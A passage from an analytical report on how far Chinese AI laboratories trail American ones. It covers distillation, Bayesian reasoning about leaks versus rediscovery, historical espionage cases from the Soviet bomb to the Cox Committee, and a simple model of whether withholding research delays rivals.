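Release dates are another weak point, because a laboratory may finish a model long before releasing it. Suppose the leader's best internal model is three months ahead of its public one, while the rival releases everything at once. The real lag is then ten months, not seven, and a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute is roughly level with it in methods rather than eight months ahead. An unreleased Chinese model would bias the estimate the other way. Companies have reasons to release their best work because they need customers and investors, but a military programme has no such need.

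### Methods that work better at large scale

The formula assumes that a developer's *A* is the same for small and large training runs. But some methods help more in larger runs, as the transformer did in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Epoch AI argues that such methods favour companies with more compute.

For the indirect estimate, this means that a rival can know everything the leader knows and still look less efficient. Suppose efficiency rises with compute as

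*A* = *a* × *C*^0.2

where *a* stands for the quality of the methods and the exponent 0.2 is only an illustration. If two developers have identical methods and one has a tenth of the compute, the smaller one's measured efficiency is lower by a factor of 10^0.2, or about 1.6. At threefold growth an analyst would read that as five months of missing knowledge.

A single standard exponent can't correct the bias, because the benefit of most other methods in those experiments did not grow with scale. Hidden chips and tests that overstate its models' abilities cause the opposite error, making the rival look better informed than it is, but there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel.

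### Distillation and the part left over

The formula counts the benefit of distillation as algorithmic efficiency, although the rival has learned no new method. Epoch AI guesses, on evidence it calls patchy, that distillation could reduce the compute needed several-fold. In one of its examples, an open model called Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training text. Its training process included distillation among other techniques.

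If distillation saves a factor of three in compute, which is well within the range of reasonable guesses, that equals a year of progress at the threefold annual rate. A rival with a tenth of the compute that seemed eight months ahead would then be about four months behind in the methods it could use without distillation.

*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a market commentary, gives a secondhand account of a similar calculation by the Institute for Progress. The Institute estimates that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. The measured lead is about 6.5 months, and the Institute credits distillation with closing roughly half the gap. At the fifteenfold annual growth used above, a 16-fold advantage is worth about 12 months, so 13 months is a reasonable estimate for two sides with equally good methods.

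If an analyst estimates distillation's effect by subtracting the measured lead from the expected one, the result isn't independent evidence that distillation matters that much. The analyst could equally attribute the difference to better engineering, stolen secrets or an undercount of Chinese chips.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives much the same numbers. It puts China six to seven months behind, and 13 to 14 if Chinese laboratories couldn't follow American ones. It calls the benefit of following "drafting", after cyclists who ride in the leader's slipstream. Besides distillation, the term covers methods that American laboratories have already proved, cheap ready-made training exercises, and espionage. The LessWrong essay *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) also counts smuggled chips among the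 capabilities that China derives from the United States. The figures in these articles are so close that they may come from the same calculation, so their agreement can't be taken as independent confirmation.

The disagreement over distillation has continued since the agencies' advisory in September 2026. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that much of China's "apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says distillation is not the major factor, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, cites analysts who partly credit efficiency. A lag can't settle this, because both sides are explaining the same leftover number. It also can't show whether a rival knows any particular method, because two laboratories with equal efficiency may have reached it with different techniques,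 each unaware of some that the other uses routinely.

### Why shared tricks leave a compute gap open

Epoch AI's essay examines whether laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' compute can catch up through better algorithms. Its main point follows from the formula. If both sides adopt the same improvement, both values of *A* rise by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change and a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold. To close the gap, the laboratory with less compute needs improvements that help it more than they help its competitors. Epoch considers three ways to get them.

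Epoch doubts that the poorer laboratory will innovate faster and thinks the opposite more likely. A laboratory needs compute to find out whether an idea works at scale, and experiments take up most of the research budget. American laboratories also pay junior researchers more, around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, by Epoch's estimate. Still, DeepSeek's GRPO and latent attention show that a poorer laboratory can invent better methods, and scarcity gives it a good reason to take risks on methods that save compute.

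Copying helps poorer laboratories sooner than richer ones. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But even a follower that knows a rival's method perfectly has to train a new model, which might take three months, and the leader keeps advancing in that time. American laboratories can also copy Chinese methods, as Meta did with GRPO. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that copying has not spared them the research.

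Distillation is the one route that clearly favours the follower, since the leader has no stronger model to query. Epoch expects it to narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. A follower must still do its own large-scale reinforcement learning, and the leader can restrict its best models to internal use or selected customers.

The measured lags fit this argument fairly well. With equal methods, a tenfold compute gap should produce a lag of about ten months. The average measured lag is seven months, which means that Chinese laboratories gained roughly a factor of two from something that didn't help the Americans equally. Distillation would more than account for that gain, since Epoch estimates its benefit at several-fold. On those figures, Chinese laboratories' own methods are somewhat behind the American ones, but not by much. If the true compute gap were only fivefold, this conclusion would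 fail, because there would be no advantage to explain and subtracting the benefit of distillation would put Chinese methods further behind.

The argument also implies that a rival gains only a limited amount from any one secret. If an American laboratory has used a method for a year and a Chinese laboratory then obtains it, the Chinese laboratory removes one disadvantage but still has only a fraction of the chips. A method that doubled efficiency would be equivalent to doubling the compute behind every later model. The Chinese laboratory would need several such methods to offset a tenfold shortage of compute, and the leader would have to make no progress in the meantime.

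New American chip controls may soon change the compute side of the calculation. Tencent's president has told analysts that the controls will slow the training of its Hunyuan models, according to Hindustan Times, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reports that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind. A nine-month lag could result from reduced compute alone, without any loss of access to American ideas. If the compute behind Chinese models fell from a tenth of the leader's to a sixteenth as the lag grew from seven months to nine, the efficiency ratio would stay at 2.1.

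## Combining the evidence: lessons from earlier intelligence estimates

Technical reports, job moves, theft cases and model tests each show only part of what a rival knows. To judge whether a particular method leaked, an analyst has to combine them and decide how much weight to give each. American intelligence agencies have faced this problem since the 1940s, and in three cases enough became known later to show how well they handled it.

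### Leak or independent rediscovery

Suppose an American laboratory has kept a training method secret for a year, and a rival's new model turns out to use it. Either the method leaked or the rival found it independently. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the odds of a leak:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of seeing the evidence if there was a leak ÷ chance of seeing it if there was not)

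The part in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. The numbers in this example are purely illustrative:

- Before examining the model, the analyst puts the odds of a leak at 1 to 3, a probability of 25 per cent.
- The rival's version shares an odd design choice with the original, such as an arbitrary setting where many other values would have worked as well. The analyst expects to see such a match in 60 per cent of leaks and 10 per cent of rediscoveries, so it is six times likelier under a leak.
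- The rival had earlier published experiments of its own that led towards the method. The analyst expects a public trail like this in 70 per cent of rediscoveries and 20 per cent of leaks, so it is 3.5 times likelier under rediscovery.

The odds are then 1/3 × 6 ÷ 3.5, or 4 to 7, which is a probability of about 36 per cent.

Counting imaginary cases gives the same answer. Of 400 cases, 100 are leaks and 300 are rediscoveries. The odd design choice appears in 60 of the leaks and 30 of the rediscoveries. A public trail appears in 12 of those 60 and 21 of those 30, so 12 of the 33 cases with both features are leaks.

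An analyst who considered only the odd design choice would have put the chance of a leak at 67 per cent. This mistake is easy to make because a suspicious match attracts attention, while the rival's earlier experiments are found only if someone searches its old papers.

If the search finds no trail, the inference depends on how much the rival normally publishes. For a company as open as DeepSeek, a missing trail is evidence of a leak. On the same assumptions, the trail would be missing in 80 per cent of leaks and 30 per cent of rediscoveries, so finding none raises the probability of a leak from 67 to 84 per cent. A military programme publishes nothing in either case, so a missing trail leaves the probability at 67 per cent.

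The analyst can multiply the two ratios only if the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether there was a leak. If the rival's earlier experiments would have led it to the odd design choice anyway, the match is more likely under rediscovery, so a ratio of six is too high. A match is very strong evidence of a leak if the rival copied a mistake, but hardly any evidence if the hardware forces everyone to make the same choice.

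Leak and rediscovery can also overlap. A rival may already have most of a method and learn from a leak only that the method is worth pursuing. DeepSeek's work on reasoning models was a similar mixed case, although the hint came from OpenAI's public announcement, not a leak. An analyst should therefore decide beforehand how much outside help counts as a leak.

The starting odds matter as much as the evidence. If the analyst had started at 1 to 1, the answer would have been 63 per cent, and at 1 to 10 it would have been 15 per cent. Nobody has measured how often secret AI methods leak, so two careful analysts could disagree by that much.

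### Likelihood and confidence

US intelligence agencies have rules for reporting a result like this. Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), requires analysts to use fixed terms for how likely something is. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) gives two sets of terms, and strongly encourages analysts not to mix them:

| Probability | First set | Second set |
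|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

A 36 per cent chance of a leak counts as "unlikely". Confidence is separate from likelihood and concerns the basis for the judgement, including the quality and quantity of the sources and how much depends on assumptions. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst might write: "The rival is unlikely to have obtained the method through a leak. We have low confidence in this judgement, because the starting odds and both likelihood ratios are guesses." A reader then knows that one good new source could completely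 change the answer.

ODNI also requires analysts to assess plausible alternative explanations, separate information from assumptions, and name developments that would change their judgement. In the example, an internal document from the rival dated before the supposed leak would be strong evidence of rediscovery.

The confidence rule has not worked well in practice. According to a 2024 paper from the National Intelligence University, the directive never defined the confidence levels, so agencies apply different criteria and many analysts seem to settle on "moderate". The paper also notes that likelihood and confidence are not fully separable. For example, calling an invasion almost certain makes no sense if confidence in that judgement is low. Much the same objection applies to Jacob Coxon's estimate of a 90 per cent chance of Chinese spies at OpenAI and Anthropic. If the evidence is thin,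 an estimate that high needs some other strong reason to support it.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

In September 1944 the two scientists who oversaw American weapons research, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned the secretary of war that a technically capable country could match the American position in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years. In July 1948 the CIA estimated that the first Soviet bomb would come in mid-1950 at the earliest and most probably in mid-1953.

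The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The CIA repeated its estimate that the first Soviet bomb would probably come in mid-1953 in a memorandum dated 20 September, three days before President Truman announced the test.

The forecasts of a long wait for a Soviet bomb relied heavily on uranium being scarce. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the known high-grade ore, and American analysts knew little about what Soviet physicists were doing with the rest. They also did not know about Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos and given Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Ted Hall, another Los Alamos physicist, had also supplied the design independently. British investigators identified Fuchs from decrypted Soviet cables, and he confessed in January 1950.

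Few thefts are documented as fully as this one. The cables and the confession show that Fuchs took the design, and Soviet records and memoirs that became available decades later show that Soviet scientists understood and used it. They deliberately copied the American bomb for their first one because Stalin wanted the fastest and most reliable route. Having two sources also reassured them that the design was not an American trick.

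Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without them, which implies a saving of two to three years. This is an informed judgement, but it fits the fact that Soviet physicists tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design in September 1951. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), questions whether espionage saved any time at all, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously, though he thinks it certainly reduced their uncertainty. Holloway's position is more convincing, since checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one. But estimates still range from zero to three years for what is probably the best-documented theft of a secret weapon in history, which suggests that any estimate of the time saved by stealing an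 AI method will be imprecise.

Holloway's dates also help to explain the CIA's error. The agency's most probable date was nearly four years too late. Espionage accounts for two to three of those years, and most of the remainder probably came from underrating the Soviet programme. Groves was wrong by as much as 16 years, and espionage can explain only a small part of that. Bush and Conant, who had asked how long a competent country would need, came closest. If Holloway is right, though, the Soviet Union would have missed their timetable without the spies' help.

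Published information contributed too. Less than a week after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government released the Smyth Report, an official account of how the Manhattan Project had worked. It left out the bomb's design but described the methods for separating uranium and indicated which approaches had been worth pursuing. Groves allowed its release because he thought the valuable secrets were technical details. His critics thought the general outline would save a rival more time, and Gordin judges that the critics were closer to the truth. Soviet engineers used the report as a textbook and filled its gaps with material from spies, so no one can say how much either source would have helped on its own.

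### The technology-transfer dispute of the 1980s

By 1982 American officials feared that the Soviet Union was using Western technology to close the military gap. Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, said Soviet intelligence worked "like a gigantic vacuum cleaner" and listed open access to knowledge among the weaknesses it exploited. According to the National Academies, the government had already got scientists to withdraw papers from international meetings at short notice and told university researchers working on microelectronics for the Pentagon that export controls would apply to their results.

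The National Academies set up a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to find out how much technology was leaking to the Soviet Union through science. The panel was unusually well placed to judge because the CIA, the FBI and the Defense Intelligence Agency gave it secret briefings, and six members with the highest clearances saw more. Its report, *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), concluded that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of military technology, but that "very little" of it came from universities and open scientific communication.

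The National Academies panel divided the problem into four steps: an adversary tries to get information, obtains it, absorbs it into its own technology, and gains military strength. The panel found that the evidence was best for the first step, which is the poorest measure of the harm done, incomplete for absorption, and fragmentary for military gain. Intelligence officials estimated that Soviet and East European intelligence services had collected about 70 per cent of the militarily significant technology that the Soviet Union acquired. They attributed only a small percentage to exchanges of scientists and students.

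According to *Memorandum from the Intelligence Subpanel* (Deutch, Killian and colleagues, 1982), the six members with security clearances found that every militarily important loss investigators had traced came from outside universities and free scientific exchange. The cases involving academic visitors were mostly breaches of hospitality, such as studying outside the agreed field. Some intelligence officers had counted long hours in the library as suspicious, but the six members noted that most American researchers would also be suspects by that standard.

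Deutch and colleagues acknowledged that their negative finding had limits, since intelligence agencies had concentrated on larger channels and had not looked specifically at open communication. They also admitted that tracing a loss to a particular Soviet weapon would be very difficult in any case. The absence of evidence would mean more if the agencies had searched for it properly. Corson was less cautious in public. *Panel Discounts Scientific Security Leaks*, a press report from the time, says some of Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger's staff believed a lot was flowing out of universities, and quotes Corson's reply that there was "simply no evidence for that".

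The panel recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless the technology met all four of these tests:

- it is developing quickly, with a short time from basic science to application;
- it has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques;
- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
- the United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

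For the few cases that met all four criteria but did not justify classification, the strictest measures the National Academies suggested were barring certain foreign nationals from a project and giving the funding agency 60 days to request changes to a paper.

Three years later, the Office of the Secretary of Defense published much more detailed figures in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). Many of them probably came from a French source inside Soviet intelligence, code-named Farewell, who had begun supplying documents in 1981. The report names no author, but the CIA almost certainly wrote it. In *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence told the recipient that the report's graphics and style might look familiar.

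The report's main claim was that virtually all Soviet military research projects, more than 5,000 a year, benefited from Western technology. Weinberger told reporters that the Soviets were "advancing their military programs by several years" as a result (Los Angeles Times, 1985).

The details support a more modest conclusion. Soviet collectors obtained about 100,000 documents a year and between 6,000 and 10,000 pieces of hardware. Soviet military projects used 20 per cent of the documents and half of the hardware. Across 5,000 projects, that averages four documents and at most one piece of hardware each. Acquisitions cut out or shortened a stage of research in 27 per cent of the projects. In about two-thirds, they only "raised the technical level", which could mean a large improvement or a small one. The Office of the Secretary of Defense says the basic time for fielding advanced Soviet weapons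 stayed about the same. Western technology made the weapons better and freed resources for other work.

The financial figures are also hard to interpret. The Soviet commission that ran the programme set aside about 2.5 billion roubles for purchases from 1976 to 1980 and recorded savings of 1.4 billion in research costs for those years. This doesn't prove the programme lost money, because Soviet agencies may not have spent the whole fund and the recorded savings cover only part of what they collected. The Office of the Secretary of Defense notes that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings to make themselves look important, yet calls these figures conservative.

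Some acquisitions were clearly valuable. The Soviets estimated that documents on the F-18 fighter's radar saved them five years of development on a radar for their own aircraft. Soviet engineers copied an Intel processor so closely that they kept its part number, an odd design choice that points to copying. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), by Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson, used the records of East Germany's foreign intelligence service from 1970 to 1989 and found that espionage helped East German industries catch up with West German ones. Most of the benefit came from a small number of high-quality reports, and it was largest in industries that were already close to the West German level.

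The 1985 figures largely support the Corson panel's conclusion about universities. The collectors most closely connected with academic and open channels, such as the Soviet Academy of Sciences, accounted for about 20 per cent of the Soviet requests that were fully met, but only about 5 per cent of the technology that the Soviets judged most significant. However, about 90 per cent of the documents were unclassified, and studies by NASA and its contractors were the most important unclassified source on aerospace. Open information was therefore more useful to the Soviet military than the panel's conclusion might suggest, though much of it was engineering reports rather than basic science.

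The same week Weinberger presented these figures, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which mostly sided with the Corson panel. The White House (1985) announced that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Where national security required control, the government would rely mainly on classification. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* welcomed the directive as a milestone in a debate that had gone on since a 1976 Pentagon advisory report. But *Continuing debate over science and secrecy* warned that the wording left the administration a loophole.

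The White House's 1985 directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, is narrower than its reputation suggests. It covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. An AI company's unpublished training methods fall outside that definition.

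### Chinese nuclear espionage and the Cox Committee

On 25 May 1999, a select committee of the House of Representatives, chaired by the Republican Christopher Cox, published a declassified report on China's acquisition of American military technology. All nine members, including four Democrats, had approved it. The committee said China had stolen classified information on seven American nuclear warheads, including every type then deployed on ballistic missiles, and that this gave it design information "on a par with our own".

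A key piece of evidence was a Chinese document dated 1988, which a man gave to American officials in 1995. It contained classified details of the W88, a compact warhead carried on submarine missiles. China was very unlikely to have arrived at such specific details by chance, so the document was strong evidence that it had obtained American secrets. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the man, and nobody has convincingly explained why China would reveal that it had the secrets.

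The intelligence agencies had released the main findings of their own damage assessment a month earlier, on 21 April, after a panel led by the retired admiral David Jeremiah reviewed them. The agencies agreed that China had used espionage to obtain at least basic design information on several modern American warheads, including the W88, and that this had probably accelerated its work on future weapons. But they did not know whether China had any blueprints, and they thought Chinese designers had more likely used the information to guide their own programme than to copy American weapons.

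The assessment also listed other sources of China's progress, including scientific contacts, publications, press leaks, declassified American material and China's own research. The agencies said they could not determine how much each had contributed. They added that China's collection effort had not yet led to any apparent modernization of its deployed strategic force.

In December 1999 Stanford University's security research centre published *The Cox Committee Report: An Assessment*, edited by Michael May, a former director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. One contributor, the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, had been among the six cleared members of the Corson panel. The essays argued that the committee had used inflammatory language, got important facts wrong and drawn conclusions that its evidence did not support. Nicholas Rostow, a former committee staff member, replied with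 a list of what he called 50 factual errors in the essays.

The critics and the committee disagreed more about how useful the secrets were than about whether China had stolen them. The public record supports the critics on usefulness. China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, less than three years after its first atomic bomb, so its physicists evidently did not need American help to design advanced weapons. A few measurements of a warhead also do not replace testing. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests and China 45, and China stopped testing in 1996. China's first solid-fuelled intercontinental missile entered service only around 2006, and the Pentagon first reported Chinese missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 2015. The stolen information may have improved those weapons, but China did not suddenly catch up with the United States.

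The search for the source went badly. The evidence of a leak did little to identify who was responsible. Investigators concentrated on Los Alamos and on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist there, although hundreds of other offices and contractors had received information about the W88. In December 1999 prosecutors charged Lee with 59 counts of mishandling classified data, but never with giving the warhead design to China. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before he pleaded guilty to one count and the judge apologized to him.

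The damage assessment has held up best, mainly because the agencies, unlike the Cox Committee, separated the question of whether China had taken secrets from the question of what it had gained. They were firm that it had taken secrets but admitted that they could not measure its gains.

### The same errors in estimates about AI

Counts of stolen material are often the only numbers available, but they measure the size of the effort rather than the gain. The Soviet Union took in 100,000 documents a year in the early 1980s without fielding weapons any faster, while a single description of the plutonium bomb may have saved it years. Anthropic's count of 16 million exchanges with its Claude models has the same limitation.

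Underrating a rival's scientists distorts the starting odds. Suppose the analyst in the example had believed that Chinese engineers rarely invent anything, and so had started with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a leak. The same evidence would then give a 94 per cent chance of a leak, and the rival's published experiments would hardly have changed the estimate. DeepSeek's record of original methods makes such odds difficult to defend. An analyst can also make the opposite mistake of crediting everything to a rival's talent, and so miss a spy like Klaus Fuchs. The CIA's forecasters in 1949 did not know how much help Soviet physicists had received.

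The figures also usually come from people with a stake in the result. Weinberger wanted tighter controls on technology, and the Soviet managers whose statistics he used wanted credit for their savings. Universities had an interest in a low figure, because a high one would have brought restrictions on their students and papers. The same caution applies to the dispute between American agencies and Helen Toner over how much distillation matters, because much of the public evidence comes from competitors of the accused companies.

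An interested party's figures can still be right, and an analyst who ignored them would have very little to work with. The most useful parts are often those that weaken the author's own case. A report meant to alarm the public conceded that Soviet weapons took as long as ever to field. Michael Kratsios's admission that distilled copies fall short of the originals is useful for the same reason.

In all three cases, the evidence that most changed the estimates came from inside the rival's programme: Soviet cables and archives, Farewell's documents, and the Chinese paper of 1988. No comparable material on Chinese AI companies is public.

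## Does what rivals already know weaken the case for withholding?

Without documents from inside Chinese laboratories, any estimate of what they know will be rough. But even if they know most of what American laboratories know, whether an American laboratory gains anything by withholding its next result depends on how the Chinese laboratories learned so much, and on whether they will learn the next result the same way.

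### The argument from prior knowledge

The strongest form of the argument against withholding a paper is that it keeps the result from universities, smaller companies and allies, while the rival the laboratory was worried about gets it anyway. Chinese models are only months behind American ones. Chinese laboratories have invented important methods themselves, so they would probably find the next one before long. They may also have people inside American laboratories or have hacked into them, in which case they don't need to find it themselves.

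The argument doesn't require certainty about any of these points. Rivals' parity, their talent and their spies each reduce how long withholding can delay them, while its disadvantages for everyone else stay the same.

Captain Dotterrer's article for the Modern War Institute gives the fullest version of this argument, which he calls "idea fluidity". He compares AI with the atomic bomb. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for generations, yet only nine countries have built a bomb, because governments can deny others enriched uranium and precision equipment. The equivalent materials for AI are sold commercially, and some have got past export controls. He concludes that the advantage goes to whoever uses ideas fastest, so computing power, engineers and speed of adoption matter more than discovery.

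*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that confidentiality agreements and trade secret law may stop a researcher from passing on specific information, but not from taking general expertise to the next job. Marc Andreessen went further, assuming that China had fully penetrated every American laboratory and was getting "nightly downloads" of their research and code.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener made an older version of the argument in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He thought stored information loses value quickly as science advances, and that a country is safest when its own research keeps up. "There is no Maginot Line of the brain," he wrote, after the border fortifications that failed to protect France in 1940. As an example, he described an equation he had helped solve, which came up in three separate military projects during the war. Secrecy kept the projects apart,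 so scientists had to make the same discovery three times, losing six months to a year and probably more. Wiener told the story to criticize secrecy, but it is also rare evidence of how long capable people take to rediscover something.

### Aschenbrenner and the next breakthrough

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case on the other side in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He agreed that security at American laboratories was terrible, but thought this was a reason to fix it, because the most important discoveries were still to come.

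He argued that laboratories published nearly everything until about 2022, which made it easy to underrate the value of secrets. Since then, the leading laboratories had stopped publishing and were working on methods to get past the "data wall", the point at which developers run out of useful internet text. He expected these methods to come from reinforcement learning, synthetic data and similar techniques. He thought that if American laboratories kept them secret, the advantage might be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much computing power.

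Old leaks are a weak argument against withholding new research. The messages that a hacker took from OpenAI in 2023 can't contain a method invented in 2026, and any methods they do describe have aged. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, similarly argues that the most valuable targets are the models that developers have not yet released.

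Fast progress makes past leaks matter less, but it also limits how long a new secret is worth guarding, because the next breakthrough will become outdated too.

Aschenbrenner forecast that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to the Chinese government "in the next 12-24 months", which meant by June 2026 at the latest. That date has passed, and the public record neither confirms nor refutes him. No major training method is publicly known to have reached China through a leak in those two years, but a theft that nobody detected would not appear in the public record. Linwei Ding copied files from Google before Aschenbrenner made his forecast, and they mostly concerned hardware and the software that runs it. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that American security agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation,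 which passes on some of a model's abilities but not the method used to train it.

Other parts of his case are easier to check. He was right that reinforcement learning would drive the next advances and that laboratories would go on publishing less. He was mostly wrong that Chinese laboratories would be stuck without American secrets. DeepSeek had published GRPO, its reinforcement learning algorithm, four months before his essay, and it released R1 seven months after the essay. He also expected American laboratories to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but the measured lag is months. It is hard to believe that leaks closed the gap in reasoning models, as his supporters could argue, because DeepSeek had already done so much of the work in public. He seems to have underrated the rival's own scientists, as the CIA did in 1949.

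### Why a well-informed rival gets more from each result

DeepSeek's record can support withholding research just as well as it supports the more common conclusion that withholding is futile, because its engineers are good enough to do a great deal with the next paper.

The classic study of this ability, Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), argues that a company's absorptive capacity, which includes both recognizing the value of outside information and using it, depends largely on what the company already knows. In one experiment it cites, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed. Similarly, companies that do their own research are better at using other people's, so research spending produces both discoveries and a greater ability to learn.

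The history of Chinese AI fits this well. The team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University needed about two months to get GRPO working as well as DeepSeek had, and a weaker team might never have managed it. In East Germany, too, industrial espionage helped most in industries already close to the West German level.

Cohen and Levinthal also doubted that a company could simply buy this capacity. New technical staff take a long time to become useful, and they need colleagues who can understand them. A state with no research base would therefore gain little from a few expensive recruits. A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may even face "lockout", where it can't tell which new developments matter and so can never catch up. Withholding papers is unlikely to lock China out, because its laboratories do plenty of their own research.

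But Cohen and Levinthal also argue in the same paper that learning and inventing draw on the same knowledge and are nearly the same mental process. A rival that is better at using a result is therefore also better at discovering it without help. The first ability makes withholding more valuable, while the second makes it less valuable.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that publication does little for someone who would have obtained the knowledge anyway, which they call "counterfactual possession", or for someone who can't apply it. The people who benefit most are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use the result but not to find it. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about criminals and governments that might misuse published AI research, but their reasoning applies to any rival.

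Withholding a result matters for actors who could use it but could not have discovered it themselves, and who these actors are depends on the result. If only a handful of scientists in the world could have made the discovery, they include even very strong laboratories. If the release includes code that anyone can run, they include people with little skill. So it makes little sense to ask whether China as a whole is too advanced for withholding to matter. DeepSeek may be able to develop a new variant of reinforcement learning on its own, but may be far from able to work out a data recipe that took a thousand failed experiments.

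### A simple model of delay

The following model of the trade-off is this report's own, and its numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

A laboratory makes a discovery and keeps it secret. The rival may rediscover it, at a rate of *r* per year, or get it through a leak, at a rate of *l* per year. A rate of 1 means that a rival still without the method has about an 8 per cent chance of getting it in any given month. If the rates stay constant and the two routes are independent, the chance that the rival still lacks the method after *t* years is

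e^(−(*r* + *l*)*t*)

and the average wait is 1/(*r* + *l*) years. The wait matters only if the rival could have used the result, which has probability *a*. Compared with publishing on the first day, withholding therefore denies the rival, on average,

usable months = 12 × *a* / (*r* + *l*)

| Rival | *a* | *r* | *l* | Average delay (months) | Usable months denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely able to use AI research | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0 | 120 | 2.4 |
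| Ill-informed | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0 | 48 | 9.6 |
| Well-informed | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 10.8 |
| About to find it anyway | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Well-informed, with access | 0.9 | 1 | 4 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The well-informed rival rediscovers the method four times as fast as the ill-informed one, but withholding sets it back slightly more (10.8 months versus 9.6) because it is also 4.5 times as likely to be able to use the result. That small gap is not meaningful in itself. If the well-informed rival's *r* were 1.5, its setback would drop to 7.2 months.

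Whatever the numbers, more knowledge strengthens the case for withholding if it raises *a* by a larger factor than it raises *r* + *l*, and otherwise weakens it. Since *a* can't go above 1 but *r* can keep rising, the case must eventually weaken as a rival improves. As in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, withholding gains most against rivals with moderate knowledge and little against those who know very little or a great deal.

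The argument from prior knowledge works only for standing access, which raises the leak rate without making the rival any better at research. In the table, standing access cuts the benefit of withholding by four-fifths.

But it works only where the rival has that access. Jacob Coxon claims, according to NDTV, that China almost certainly has spies in two American laboratories. That would not justify using the last row for every result. Suppose the chance is 90 per cent, as he estimates, and a spy who is there has a one-in-three chance of being close enough to a particular result to pass it on. The rival then has a 30 per cent chance of access to that result, and withholding it still denies the rival about 8.2 usable months on average.

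### Closing the channel

People who agree that the laboratories are insecure disagree about what to do. Horowitz's podcast page calls secrecy a delusion, while Aschenbrenner and Coxon want vetting and better security. In the model, withholding achieves little while *l* is 4, but a laboratory that reduced *l* to zero would gain 8.6 usable months on every later result it withheld. Smaller reductions would also help, with a gain of 3.6 months if *l* is 2 and 7.2 months if it is 0.5.

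Better security helps only with results that the laboratory doesn't publish, since anyone can read a published paper. Security and withholding therefore make each other more valuable, and it is a mistake to judge either one as if the other were fixed.

Aschenbrenner thought labs could protect their secrets. He guessed that only dozens of people at a lab need the key details of any one breakthrough, few enough for the lab to vet and monitor. He pointed to trading firms, which keep their secrets even though employees told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage. This is encouraging, but trading firms mostly have to worry about other trading firms, not about an intelligence service with a budget of billions.

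*AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes two ways to vet researchers. The government could extend its security clearances to those in sensitive jobs, or run narrower checks, for example for ties to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' central principle is to divide up information so that few people know the whole of any secret. They would also restrict researchers' travel and communication to guard against the most capable states, and they doubt that companies could manage all of this without government help.

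Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are recruiting from American intelligence agencies. The chief executive of Strider, a company that sells intelligence on state threats, told her that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries.

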